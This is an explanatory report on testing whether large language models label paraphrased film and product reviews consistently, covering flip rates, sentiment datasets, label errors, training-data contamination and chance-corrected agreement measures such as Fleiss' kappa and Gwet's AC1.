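# Sentiment classification as a test of whether large language models give the same answer to rephrased inputs

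## What does it mean for a model to disagree with itself about a review?

Sentiment classification is the task of labeling a text, for example as positive or negative, according to the opinion it expresses. Companies use it to sort customer reviews and to follow what people post about them on social media. A large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, can do the task without special training when a user pastes in a review and asks for a label. A researcher can then reword the review so that its meaning stays the same and ask again. If the label changes, the model has given two answers to what looks like one question. Researchers count such changes to measure how inconsistent a model is.

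The labels come from a fixed list. *Sentiment Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks with two labels (positive and negative), three (adding neutral) and five (from very negative to very positive). The text can be a whole review, a single sentence, or a sentence plus one thing it mentions, such as the food at a restaurant. In the simplest task, the model labels a whole review positive or negative, even if the reviewer liked only half the film.

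What the user sends to the model is the prompt, and in this task it has two parts, the instruction and the review. Zhang and colleagues build their instructions from the name of the task, a definition that lists the allowed labels, and the format of the answer. A short instruction on that pattern might read:

> Sentiment classification. Decide whether the review below is positive or negative overall. Reply with one word: positive or negative.

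Some researchers ask the model to answer with a digit. The sentiment prompt in *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) includes the line "Answer with 1 for positive, 0 for negative". *FLUKE* is a set of tests that make small linguistic changes to a text and compare a model's predictions before and after.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) uses two methods to turn a model's output into a label. The first searches the model's written answer for the label words and assigns no label if it finds none or more than one. The second compares the probabilities the model computes for "positive" and "negative" as the next word and takes the higher one. Both methods went wrong when the instruction left out the task and the list of labels. The models often just continued the review, and the probabilities of the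 label words were so small that comparing them was close to random. Naming the labels in the instruction fixes much of this, but not all.

### One review in five versions

Here is an invented film review with four invented rewrites, and the labels an imaginary model gave them.

| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The first hour drags, but the ending won me over and I would watch it again. | positive |
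| Rewrite 1 | Although the first hour is slow, the ending won me over, and I would see it again. | positive |
| Rewrite 2 | It drags for an hour. Then the ending won me over, and I'd watch it a second time. | positive |
| Rewrite 3 | The ending won me over after a slow first hour, and I would watch the film again. | positive |
| Rewrite 4 | The first hour is a slog, though the ending redeems it enough that I could sit through it again. | negative |

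A version set is an original review together with all its rewrites. The rewriter is the person, program or model that produces the rewrites, and the classifier is the model under test, which assigns the labels. A single language model can do both jobs, but it can make mistakes in one without making them in the other.

Rewrite 4 may have come out negative because of a weakness in the classifier that the test is meant to find. "Slog" and "sit through" are common in bad reviews, and a classifier that relies on such words will miss that this reviewer ended up with a favorable view.

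It may have been chance, since language models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, and the original might also have come out negative on another try. Small differences in computation can also shift the weights. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared word probabilities across different processors and run conditions, and found that this variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of a "negative" label for a review that is half complaints could plausibly fall in that range.

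The rewriter may also have changed the opinion. "I could sit through it again" is less enthusiastic than "I would watch it again", and some readers would call rewrite 4 a negative review. If they are right, the classifier labeled it correctly and the rewriter made the mistake, which this report calls label drift. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and we can't tell which are from the five labels alone.

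### The assumption and the count

The test assumes that a faithful rewrite should leave the label unchanged. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) made this into a standard procedure, the invariance test. It is part of CheckList, their method for testing language software, which they modelled on software engineering. The tester makes a change that should preserve the label and expects the same prediction. In one test, the researchers swapped place names in tweets about airlines, such as San Jose for Denver, and Google's commercial sentiment system failed on 20.8 percent of the cases. An invariance test compares predictions only with each other, so it can use unlabelled reviews.

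Here, a rewrite is faithful if it preserves the opinion, even if it changes the facts. Moving a tweet from San Jose to Denver is faithful in this sense. A rewrite can also keep every fact and still be unfaithful because it shifts the opinion. The human annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) compared scientific claims with their rewrites under the guideline that differences in "word choice, tone, emphasis, or formality are fine". That guideline is sensible for a claim about a table of results, but in a film review tone may convey most of the verdict. Rewrite 4 might well pass such a check even if its tone changed the opinion.

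The flip rate is the share of rewrites that the classifier labels differently from the original. In the invented version set, one of the four rewrites gets a different label, so the flip rate is 25 percent. A change from negative to positive counts the same as a change from positive to negative. The flip rate depends on which version is the original. If the classifier had labelled the original negative and all four rewrites positive, the labels would still split four to one, but the flip rate would be 100 percent. Observed agreement would be the same in both cases because it draws pairs from the whole version set.

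Published terms vary enough to cause confusion. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the research in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* uses a flip rate of the kind just described, applied to claims. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use "prediction flip rate" for a different quantity, the share of questions answered correctly in their original wording for which the majority answer across the paraphrases was wrong. They also give a matching figure for recoveries.

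Otmakhova and colleagues calculate an "unrobustness" score, the share of pairs in which the classifier is right on one version and wrong on the other. When there are two labels and both versions have the same correct label, this equals the flip rate, since any change of label is a change between right and wrong. With three labels, the score can be lower than the flip rate. If a classifier calls a positive review neutral and its rewrite negative, it has changed its label, but the score does not count the change because both answers are wrong.

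### Rewording the review, rewording the instruction, repeating the call

A test can reword the review and keep the instruction fixed (input rewording), or reword the instruction and keep the review fixed (instruction rewording). Many papers on "prompt sensitivity" or "paraphrase sensitivity" study instruction rewording, so their results don't measure the effect of rewording reviews.

Pecher and colleagues, for example, ran ten prompts of each type over the same texts, including sentences from film reviews. In *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024), Errica, Siracusano and colleagues used 30 wordings of the task description and kept the texts to be classified the same. They call their measure of this effect "sensitivity" and use "consistency" for how similar a model's predictions are across different texts of the same class. The separation between instruction and text is easiest to see in *Large Language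 Model Hacking* (2025), where the rewriter was told to paraphrase the instruction but leave the placeholder for the text unchanged.

Rewording the instruction raises a different worry from rewording the review, because a new instruction applies to every review at once and may move the line between the labels. Asking whether a reviewer liked a film is slightly different from asking whether the reviewer recommends it, and a model could reasonably answer the two questions differently. Users can easily fix part of this problem by writing one clear instruction and keeping it, but they can't control how customers word their reviews.

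Some of the measured sensitivity to instructions also comes from the experiments. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring, which rejected correct answers in unexpected words. When a language model judged the answers instead, the variation between templates fell substantially. For sentiment classification, Zhang and colleagues tried five further prompts per task on ChatGPT and saw mostly small differences, with a few outliers. This is mildly reassuring about changes to the instructions, but it doesn't show what happens when the review changes.

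In question answering, rewording the request is nearly the same as rewording the material, because the question is both. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions about facts and mathematics, so their experiment could count as either kind of rewording. Their results apply to sentiment tests only by analogy.

To measure repeat disagreement, a researcher sends a model the same review with the same instruction repeatedly and records the share of label changes. *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o scored one restaurant review 100 times on a scale from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5 between negative and positive, the same review would have been labeled negative on some calls and positive on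 others.

Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, distinguish "randomness inconsistency" from "paraphrase inconsistency". An experimenter who sends each version of a review once and counts the changed labels measures both together, since some labels might have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. Novikova and colleagues add that repeated sampling can exaggerate the problem if the experimenter sets the temperature high. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks words, and a high setting makes it produce words it would otherwise rarely use.

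### Consistency and accuracy

Accuracy measures how well a classifier's labels match the reference labels, which the experimenter treats as correct. Consistency measures how well the classifier's labels match each other. The table shows how the two combine for a version set of five texts, each with positive as its correct label.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All labels agree | Consistently right: five positive | Consistently wrong: five negative |
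| Labels differ | Inconsistent with a right majority: for example, four positive and one negative | Inconsistent with a wrong majority: for example, one positive and four negative |

Without a reference label, an experimenter can tell which row a version set belongs in but not which column. The invented review belongs at the bottom left if its correct label is positive in every version, and at the bottom right if that label is negative.

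The top right cell is the troublesome one, because its wrong answers still pass a consistency test. It can hold a large share of a model's mistakes. Of the 23,170 observations in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which include answers to questions from financial analysts' exams, only 1,213 (5.24 percent) were consistent and wrong, but they made up 60 percent of all the errors. In 77.7 percent of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants of the question. Such matches are even easier in sentiment classification with two labels, because the only wrong label for a positive review is "negative", while wrong answers to an exam question may differ.

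Accuracy can also be misleading, because it can stay nearly the same while the answers to individual questions change. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. It got 52.3 percent right in the original wording and 52.7 percent by majority vote across the rewordings. But for 16.5 percent of the questions, the grade on the original differed from the majority grade, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. Faghih and colleagues therefore also report how often a model is right on every version and how often it is right on at least one. If the correct label for the invented version set is positive, the model is right by majority vote but not on every version.

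A flip can also be an improvement. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, had language models paraphrase 5,000 reviews from the website Yelp and gave both versions to older, specialised sentiment classifiers. Between 11.5 and 17.7 percent of the labels changed, depending on the classifier and the rewriter. Shroff's name for this is "semantic drift", although it is a count of changed labels and not a measurement of meaning. With one pairing, 573 labels changed while accuracy rose from 82.2 to 88.0 percent. A gain of that size means about 290 more correct labels, so at least half or so of the changes must have been corrections. (Shroff's own breakdown, 291 gains against 282 losses, would leave accuracy almost where it was and cannot be right.)

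When rewording a review changes a model's label from wrong to right, the flip rate still counts the change as a disagreement. Otmakhova and colleagues defend the same choice for their score. They argue that a model that gets a text right only after someone rewords it still depends on the wording. This is a sound point about consistency, but it gives no reason to prefer the model's original labels.

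## Why use movie and product reviews for this test?

A rewording test needs many texts, each expressing a known opinion. Film and shopping websites have collected such texts for decades, because reviewers usually give a star rating that shows their opinion. Researchers had turned such reviews into public datasets long before large language models existed.

| Dataset | Texts | Size | Source of the label |
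|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Film reviews, often several paragraphs long | 50,000 | The reviewer's own rating out of 10 |
| SST-5 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank, five labels) | Single sentences from film reviews | About 12,000 | Average score from paid readers, cut into five bands |
| SST-2 (the same, two labels) | The same sentences without the neutral ones | About 9,600 | The same scores, cut into positive and negative |
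| Yelp | Reviews of restaurants and other local businesses | About 600,000 in the usual two-label version | The reviewer's own rating out of 5 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | Thousands to millions, depending on the version | The reviewer's own rating out of 5 |

In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) labeled IMDB reviews with a rating of 4 or less as negative and 7 or more as positive, and left out the rest. They took at most 30 reviews of any film and put no film in both the training and test halves. In an older set of 2,000 film reviews, they had found that about half the reviews in each test portion shared a film and a label with a training review. A program could do well on those test reviews just by learning characters' names.

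The SST sentences come from the website Rotten Tomatoes, and paid readers labeled them. Three people scored each text from 1 (completely negative) to 25 (completely positive), and the average was converted to a number between 0 and 1 (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026, *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*). Readers also scored phrases cut from the sentences, so many of the 215,154 items are fragments.

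### Star ratings and reader scores

A star rating records what the reviewer thought of the film, but the text may not convey that opinion well. Someone can give a film 4 out of 10 and then write mostly about the parts they enjoyed. When a program rewrites the review, the researcher keeps the original rating and assumes it still fits, since nobody can ask the reviewer to rate the new text.

Reader scores are better suited to a rewording test, because a researcher can show the rewrite to new readers and compare their scores with the old ones. But readers can also score the same text differently. Mammar Kouadri, Ouziri and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools*, found the fragment "'s a conundrum not worth solving" twice in SST, once with a score of 0.39 (negative) and once with 0.5 (neutral). Each text had three readers, so a change of eight points on the 25-point scale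 by one reader would be enough to produce that gap. They also found two copies of a sentence about the film *The Cockettes*, one scored 0.625 and the other 0.375, that differed only in capitals, punctuation and spacing. We would call a model inconsistent if it labeled one copy positive and the other negative.

IMDB has no reviews rated 5 or 6, so a rewrite usually has to change the opinion a good deal before it deserves the other label. SST-5 has no such gap between its labels, so a slightly less positive rewrite of a mildly positive sentence may be neutral. The same rewriter could therefore cause much more label drift on SST-5 than on IMDB. The risk is also higher for short texts. A long review usually repeats its verdict in several ways, but an SST sentence may express its opinion in one word, and replacing that word replaces most of the evidence.

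The datasets also differ in their mix of labels. IMDB is half positive and half negative by design, but 79 percent of the texts in the Amazon collection that Mammar Kouadri and colleagues used were positive. A program that always answered "positive" would be right on that 79 percent and would never change its answer when a text was rephrased.

### Why sentiment is convenient

Sentiment classification uses a fixed list of labels, so checking whether two answers agree takes no judgment. In open question answering, someone has to decide whether "the mid-1960s" and "around 1965" are the same answer, and *Flaw or Artifact?* showed how much false inconsistency a rigid matching rule can create. Sentiment tests also take little compute. A test with 1,000 reviews and four rewrites of each takes 5,000 calls, each returning a single word.

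The datasets also include reference labels, so a researcher can sort the changed answers into those that became correct and those that became wrong, as Shroff did with the Yelp reviews.

Models are also good at the task. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on the standard benchmarks rose from about 82 percent for early word-counting methods to 97–98 percent for large language models. A model that can't do a task has to guess, and two random guesses between two labels differ half the time, so its flip rate wouldn't measure the effect of wording. If a model gets 97 percent of reviews right, inability is a poor explanation for most of its label changes, though it may still be guessing on the few hard reviews.

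The argument is weaker with five labels. Mammar Kouadri and colleagues list published scores for an older neural network that reached 85.4 percent on SST with two labels but only 45 percent with finer labels. Neighboring labels such as "positive" and "very positive" are easy to confuse, so flips between them are less surprising and less serious.

### From adversarial examples to counting

Research on rephrased inputs has included sentiment tasks from early on. In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described "semantically equivalent adversarial examples", which are rewrites that keep a text's meaning but change a model's prediction. To debug models, they generated paraphrases automatically, looked for ones that changed the answer, and generalized these into replacement rules, such as "film" for "movie". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of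 ways to explain language models, classes the single examples as explanations of one prediction and the rules as explanations of the whole model. Searching for rewrites that break a model can show that it fails, but the failure rate in such a search doesn't indicate how often ordinary rewording would change a label.

CheckList (2020) made counting easier because the tester chooses the kind of change before running the model. Its invariance tests mostly make small edits, such as swapping place names, so they show whether irrelevant details change a model's answer but not whether a thorough rewrite does.

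Mammar Kouadri and colleagues tested rewrites of whole sentences on a large scale. They used a program to paraphrase texts from five datasets, including SST and Amazon, which produced about 35,000 version sets with 93,000 texts in all. They then ran six sentiment tools from before the era of large language models on these texts. The share of version sets in which a tool gave more than one label ranged from 8.5 percent for Vader, which uses a word list and grammar rules, to 44.8 percent for a neural network trained on SST. Some labels changed from positive to negative, rather than to neutral.

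Vader's result is less impressive than it looks, because tools of this kind call a text neutral when they find no opinion word in it, which makes agreement easy. Its average accuracy was below 50 percent. The paraphrasing program also got about 20 percent of its rewrites wrong, so the researchers used an automatic measure of word similarity to discard rewrites that were too far from the original. Such a measure can miss a change of opinion, because "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts. Some unknown part of the 8.5 to 44.8 percent is therefore label drift. *FLUKE*, by Otmakhova and colleagues, later brought large language models into this kind of testing.

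### Little room for disagreement

High accuracy makes a flip more informative, but it also makes flips rare. Suppose a model labels 98 percent of the originals and 98 percent of the rewrites correctly, and both versions of each review have the same correct label. With two possible labels, every flip includes one wrong answer, so the flip rate can't be higher than the sum of the two error rates, 4 percent. It would be zero if the model made its mistakes on the same reviews both times. The weaker classifier in Shroff's Yelp experiment had error rates that allowed flips on almost 30 percent of the reviews, and it flipped on 11.5 percent.

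When the flip rate is this low, models are hard to compare. If one model flips on 20 of 1,000 pairs and another on 30, chance could easily explain the difference. A researcher can use more reviews or pick harder ones, but the correct label for a harder review is often in doubt.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how often the labels are wrong. They trained a classifier and flagged the texts where its prediction differed from the given label. Five paid workers then read each flagged text, and the label counted as an error if fewer than three of them chose it. For IMDB, they flagged 1,310 of the 25,000 test reviews and confirmed 725 errors, or 2.9 percent. For Amazon, they flagged 533,249 reviews, had workers check a sample of 1,000, and estimated an error rate of 3.9 percent across almost ten million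 reviews. Both figures are probably too low, because nobody read the unflagged reviews.

Most of these labels are debatable rather than clearly wrong. A majority of workers preferred the opposite label for only 173 of the 725 IMDB reviews, or 0.7 percent of the test set. No answer won a majority for the other 552. In the Amazon sample, 302 reviews had a clear alternative label and 430 did not. So even though IMDB leaves out the middle ratings, it has about three times as many reviews that divided readers as reviews with a clearly wrong label.

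Wrong labels don't affect the flip rate, but they do affect any claim that a flip made the model's answer better or worse. The reviews that people disagree about are a bigger problem, because a model is probably most likely to flip on them. They make up more than 2 percent of the test, and the flip rate may be no higher than 4 percent, so a large part of the measured inconsistency could come from reviews with no single right answer. Northcutt and colleagues published their corrections, so a researcher who uses IMDB can check how many flips fall on these reviews.

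A test with only two labels can also miss a change in the model's output. If a rewriter turns a rave into faint praise and the model detects the difference, it will still answer "positive" both times, and the flip rate will be zero. Asking for a score between 0 and 1 would reveal the change, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores for one unchanged review varied widely. They also asked Mixtral 8x22B for a score and a label in separate prompts, using reviews of one London restaurant. Some reviews that the model labeled negative got fairly high scores, and some that it labeled positive got low ones, so a score may not be just a finer version of the label.

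### Where people and a model disagree

Messerschmidt and colleagues compared the labels given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with those given by the human readers of SST. They dropped texts of fewer than 20 characters, which left 150,030, and asked the model to call each one positive, negative or neutral and to justify its choice. They set the temperature to 0. For the human labels, they divided the average scores into three classes, with cutoffs at 0.4 and 0.6.

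| Human label | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 35,349 | 7,203 | 230 |
| Neutral | 14,408 | 39,082 | 3,990 |
| Positive | 2,505 | 15,601 | 31,661 |

The labels match for 71 percent of the texts, compared with the 97–98 percent that Gosai and colleagues report. Nearly all the mismatches involve the neutral label. Only 2,735 texts, or 1.8 percent, got opposite labels. The readers and GPT-4o agree on 96 percent of the texts that both called positive or negative. Most of the gap therefore comes from adding a neutral label, and a flip rate measured with three labels could differ from one measured with two for the same reason.

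The mismatches also lean toward negative. GPT-4o labeled 2,505 positive texts negative but only 230 negative texts positive, and it moved neutral texts toward negative far more often than toward positive. A rewording test could easily miss this bias, because a model that rates the original too negatively will probably do the same with the rewrites.

Two of the researchers then read 457 of the texts with opposite labels and sorted them by likely cause. They attributed 175 to context, where the verdict depends on who is reading or on knowledge from outside the text, and the other 282 to language, such as sarcasm, contradiction and comparison. Some are clear mistakes by GPT-4o, which labeled both "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" and "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit" positive. Others are less clear. GPT-4o gave a negative label to a text that begins "Ends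 with scenes so terrifying I'm still stunned", but readers gave it a high score, and the line is praise if the film is meant to frighten people. Changing "terrifying" to "gripping" might well change the model's label without changing what the reviewer meant.

Sentence fragments also cause problems. Readers scored "Going to win any academy awards" at 0.81, but GPT-4o called it negative. Messerschmidt and colleagues suggest that the model wrongly assumed a stock phrase. However, the fragment probably comes from a sentence saying that the film *isn't* going to win any, in which case the model guessed the original meaning and the readers scored only the words they saw. Rewording tests that use SST items would work better with full sentences.

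The two researchers also chose which label they preferred. They sided with GPT-4o on 71 percent of the texts that readers had called negative and the model positive, but on only 18 percent of the reverse cases. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers selected the texts. The first group included every text with a human score up to 0.4, and many of the quoted examples score close to 0.4. The second group included only texts with a score of 0.8 or more. Mildly negative ratings are easier to overrule than strongly positive ones. Over both groups, the researchers preferred the human label 56 percent of the time, which suggests that many of these texts have no label that everyone would accept.

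### Reviews the model may have seen before

Another drawback of public datasets is that the original review may be in a model's training data, perhaps with its label, while the rewrite is not. The presence of test data in training data is called contamination. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination, where the training data contain only the text, from input-and-label contamination, where they also contain the label.

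Contamination could raise or lower the flip rate. Suppose a model has memorized the published label of a hard review that it would otherwise mislabel in any wording. If it gives that label only for the original, it gets the original right and the rewrite wrong, which adds a flip that has little to do with sensitivity to wording. But the model may also recognize the rewrite and repeat the memorized label, which would make it look more consistent than it would be on a review that was not in its training data.

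A model can recognize a text in a different wording from the one it was trained on, at least after heavy training. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained models on reworded test questions and then gave them the originals. On a set of school mathematics problems, the score of a small Llama 2 model rose from 14.6 to 86.7 percent. A sentiment test reverses the order, since the model would have seen the original review in training and then be given the rewrite. In a similar experiment with general knowledge questions, the models also went through the reworded material 16 times, far more often than most reviews are likely to appear in ordinary training data.

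Both kinds of contamination are plausible for IMDB, because Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page offers all the reviews for download, and reviews on the film website appear next to their star ratings. It is harder to show that a particular model has memorized the reviews. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) tried to detect such memorization by giving GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 a dataset's name and the beginning of one of its texts, then asking for the rest. An exact or nearly exact continuation suggests that the model has seen the text. They report that GPT-4 was contaminated with AG News, WNLI and XSum, none of which is a sentiment dataset.

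The evidence for SST-2 is more direct but still thin. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, searched the data used to turn the model LLaMA into Alpaca and found eight examples of the SST-2 task. Alpaca scored 14.6 percent higher than LLaMA on SST-2. But it also scored 24.2 percent higher on another dataset, for which they found no examples, so the eight examples may have had little to do with the improvement. Messerschmidt and colleagues think GPT-4o had probably seen SST in training. If so, it was not simply repeating the labels, since its answers differed from 29 percent of them.

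A researcher can avoid much of the problem by using reviews written after the model's training data were collected. With an older dataset, it helps to compare only the rewrites with each other, because each text is then new to the model, even if the opinion behind it is not. The 173 IMDB reviews with plainly wrong labels could also be used to check for memorization. If a model gave the published wrong label to the originals much more often than to faithful rewrites, memorization would be a likely reason.

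## How is agreement across rewrites turned into a number?

Once a researcher has the labels, they have to summarize them, and the choice of summary can change the conclusion. Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews as positive or negative, each in five versions (the original and four rewrites). For 92 of the reviews, all five versions get the same label. For the other eight, four versions get one label and the fifth gets the other. Here are two tests that fit this description:

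| Labels within a version set | Balanced test | Lopsided test |
|---|---|---|
| Five positive | 48 | 90 |
| Five negative | 44 | 2 |
| Four positive, one negative | 4 | 8 |
| One positive, four negative | 4 | 0 |

The labels change with the wording equally often in both tests, but Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0.94 for the balanced test and 0.54 for the lopsided one.

### Counting flips, sets and pairs

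In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of version sets, $V$ is the number of versions in each, and $n_{ic}$ is the number of versions of review $i$ with label $c$.

The flip rate compares each rewrite with its original:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{number of rewrites labeled differently from their original}}{N(V-1)}$$

Each test has 400 rewrites. If the original has the majority label in all eight split sets, 8 rewrites flip and the flip rate is 2 percent. If the original has the odd label in all eight, 32 rewrites flip and the rate is 8 percent.

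The share of unanimous version sets is simpler:

$$\text{unanimous share}=\frac{\text{number of sets in which all } V \text{ labels match}}{N}$$

The strictest rule counts a model as consistent on an input only if it gives the same answer to every rewrite. With five rewrites, this rule treats a 4 to 1 split and a 3 to 2 split alike, so some researchers loosen it. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) asked two Llama 3 models whom a self-driving car should save, using five paraphrases of each dilemma. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9 percent of cases. Requiring only three matching answers would make the rule nearly meaningless, since at least three of any five answers must match when there are only two options.

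Observed agreement uses every pair of versions. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, give the formula for one item, which they then average over all items:

$$P_i=\frac{1}{V(V-1)}\sum_{c}n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1),\qquad P_o=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i$$

Five versions make ten pairs. Six of those pairs match in a 4 to 1 split, so $P_i$ is 0.6, and four match in a 3 to 2 split, so $P_i$ is 0.4. In both tests, $P_i$ is 1 for 92 sets and 0.6 for eight, which gives an average observed agreement of 0.968. The remaining 0.032 is the flip rate we would expect if the original were a random member of its set.

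When each review has only one rewrite, the flip rate, the share of unanimous sets and observed agreement all give the same information. A flip rate of 3 percent then means that 97 percent of the sets are unanimous and observed agreement is 0.97.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Two versions of a review can get the same label for reasons unrelated to what the review says. A program that picked labels at random, "positive" 90 percent of the time and "negative" otherwise, would give two versions the same label 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance-corrected measures are designed to discount such matches.

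Fleiss introduced his kappa in 1971 to measure agreement among several human raters. In a rewording test, the versions take the place of the raters. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, set out the formula, in which $p_c$ is the share of all labels in the test that are $c$:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\sum_c p_c^2$$

Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 when all versions of each review get the same label and both labels occur in the test. It is 0 when versions of the same review match only as often as labels drawn at random from the whole test.

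In the balanced test, 260 of the 500 labels are positive, so chance agreement is 0.52² + 0.48², or 0.501. Kappa is (0.968 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or 0.936. In the lopsided test, 482 labels are positive and chance agreement is 0.931, so kappa is (0.968 − 0.931) / (1 − 0.931), or 0.539. The eight odd labels lower agreement by 0.032 in both tests. That is a small part of the 0.499 gap between chance and perfect agreement in the balanced test, but nearly half of the 0.069 gap in the lopsided one.

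Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa in the lopsided test reflects how inconsistently the classifier gives the rarer label, negative. When one version of a review is labeled negative, another version of the same review is also labeled negative 97 percent of the time in the balanced test, but only 56 percent of the time in the lopsided test, where 8 of the 18 negative labels are the only negative label in their set. Observed agreement doesn't show this inconsistency, which matters to a company that uses the classifier to find rare complaints.

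The paradox can be extreme. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomized individuals or whole communities. The evaluators chose "individual" in 161 of 171 judgments, and all three agreed on 48 of the trials. Yet kappa, in a version closely related to Fleiss', was 0.042. (Zec and colleagues give the observed agreement as 0.842, which is 48 out of 57 and therefore the unanimous share. Their own formula counts pairs, and by that formula it was about 0.895.)

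They conclude that kappa can mislead once one category makes up more than 60 percent of the cases. That threshold looks too low for sentiment tests with high agreement. For example, with an observed agreement of 0.968, kappa would still be 0.90 if 79 percent of a classifier's labels were positive, as in the Amazon collection of Mammar Kouadri and colleagues.

Kappa can also be negative. If every version set split 4 to 1 towards positive, observed agreement would be 0.6 and kappa −0.25, since the labels would not distinguish one review from another. (Moons and Vandervieren write that kappa can reach this minimum, −1/(V − 1), only when there are at least as many labels as raters. This example reaches it with two labels and five versions.)

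### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement. For labels without an order, his alpha is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},\qquad D_e=1-\sum_c\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, which equals $1-P_o$ when no labels are missing. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, $n_c$ is the number of times label $c$ occurs in the whole test, and $n$ is the total number of labels. Alpha is 0.936 for the balanced test and 0.540 for the lopsided one, almost the same as kappa, so it doesn't avoid the paradox.

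Alpha's main advantage is that it can handle missing labels. If the model's reply to one version contains no usable label, alpha uses the pairs of labels that remain in that set. A set with only one usable label drops out. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used alpha for this reason, since its models did not always follow the instructions. The study gave 12 models 2,409 pairs of texts and images, with three wordings of each question about whether a pair was sarcastic. Leaving out unusable replies can, however, make a model look more consistent than it is. If four versions of a review come out positive and the model refuses to label the fifth, alpha treats the set as unanimous.

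Alpha can also give larger disagreements more weight, which is useful when the labels have an order. With five labels from very negative to very positive, a researcher can number them 1 to 5 and weight each disagreement by the squared distance. A change from very negative to very positive then counts 16 times as much as a change between neighboring labels. In Krippendorff's worked example, four observers rate 12 items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. Alpha rises because most of the disagreements are between neighboring values. The R package described in *krippendorffsalpha* also accepts user-defined distances, so a researcher could set how much more a flip from positive to negative counts than one from positive to neutral.

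### Gwet's AC1

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different term for chance. With $L$ possible labels, it is

$$\text{AC1}=\frac{P_o-P_\gamma}{1-P_\gamma},\qquad P_\gamma=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$$

With two labels, $P_\gamma$ is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive labels. It is largest when the labels are evenly split and shrinks as the split becomes more uneven, while the chance term in kappa grows.

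| | Balanced test | Lopsided test |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous sets | 92% | 92% |
| Observed agreement | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Chance term in kappa | 0.501 | 0.931 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.936 | 0.539 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.936 | 0.540 |
| Chance term in AC1 | 0.499 | 0.069 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.936 | 0.966 |

*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) describes Gwet's reasoning for two raters. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and flip a coin for others, so they can agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing. Nobody knows how often at least one is guessing, so Gwet estimates this from the mix of labels as $4p(1-p)$, reasoning that an even mix may be a sign of guessing.

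That assumption doesn't suit sentiment benchmarks such as IMDB, which is designed to have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. In the balanced test, Gwet's estimate implies that the classifier guesses on 99.8 percent of the reviews, which is hard to believe when it gives 92 percent of them the same label five times in a row.

Vach and Gerke's main objection is that AC1 can be high when agreement is poor. In their example, two raters each call 90 percent of the items positive and agree on 80 percent, the lowest agreement possible with those shares. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa (in Cohen's version for two raters) is −0.11. AC1 has a similar problem on the lopsided test. A program that ignored the reviews and answered "positive" at random 96.4 percent of the time would have an expected AC1 of about 0.93, close to the classifier's 0.97, and an expected kappa of about zero.

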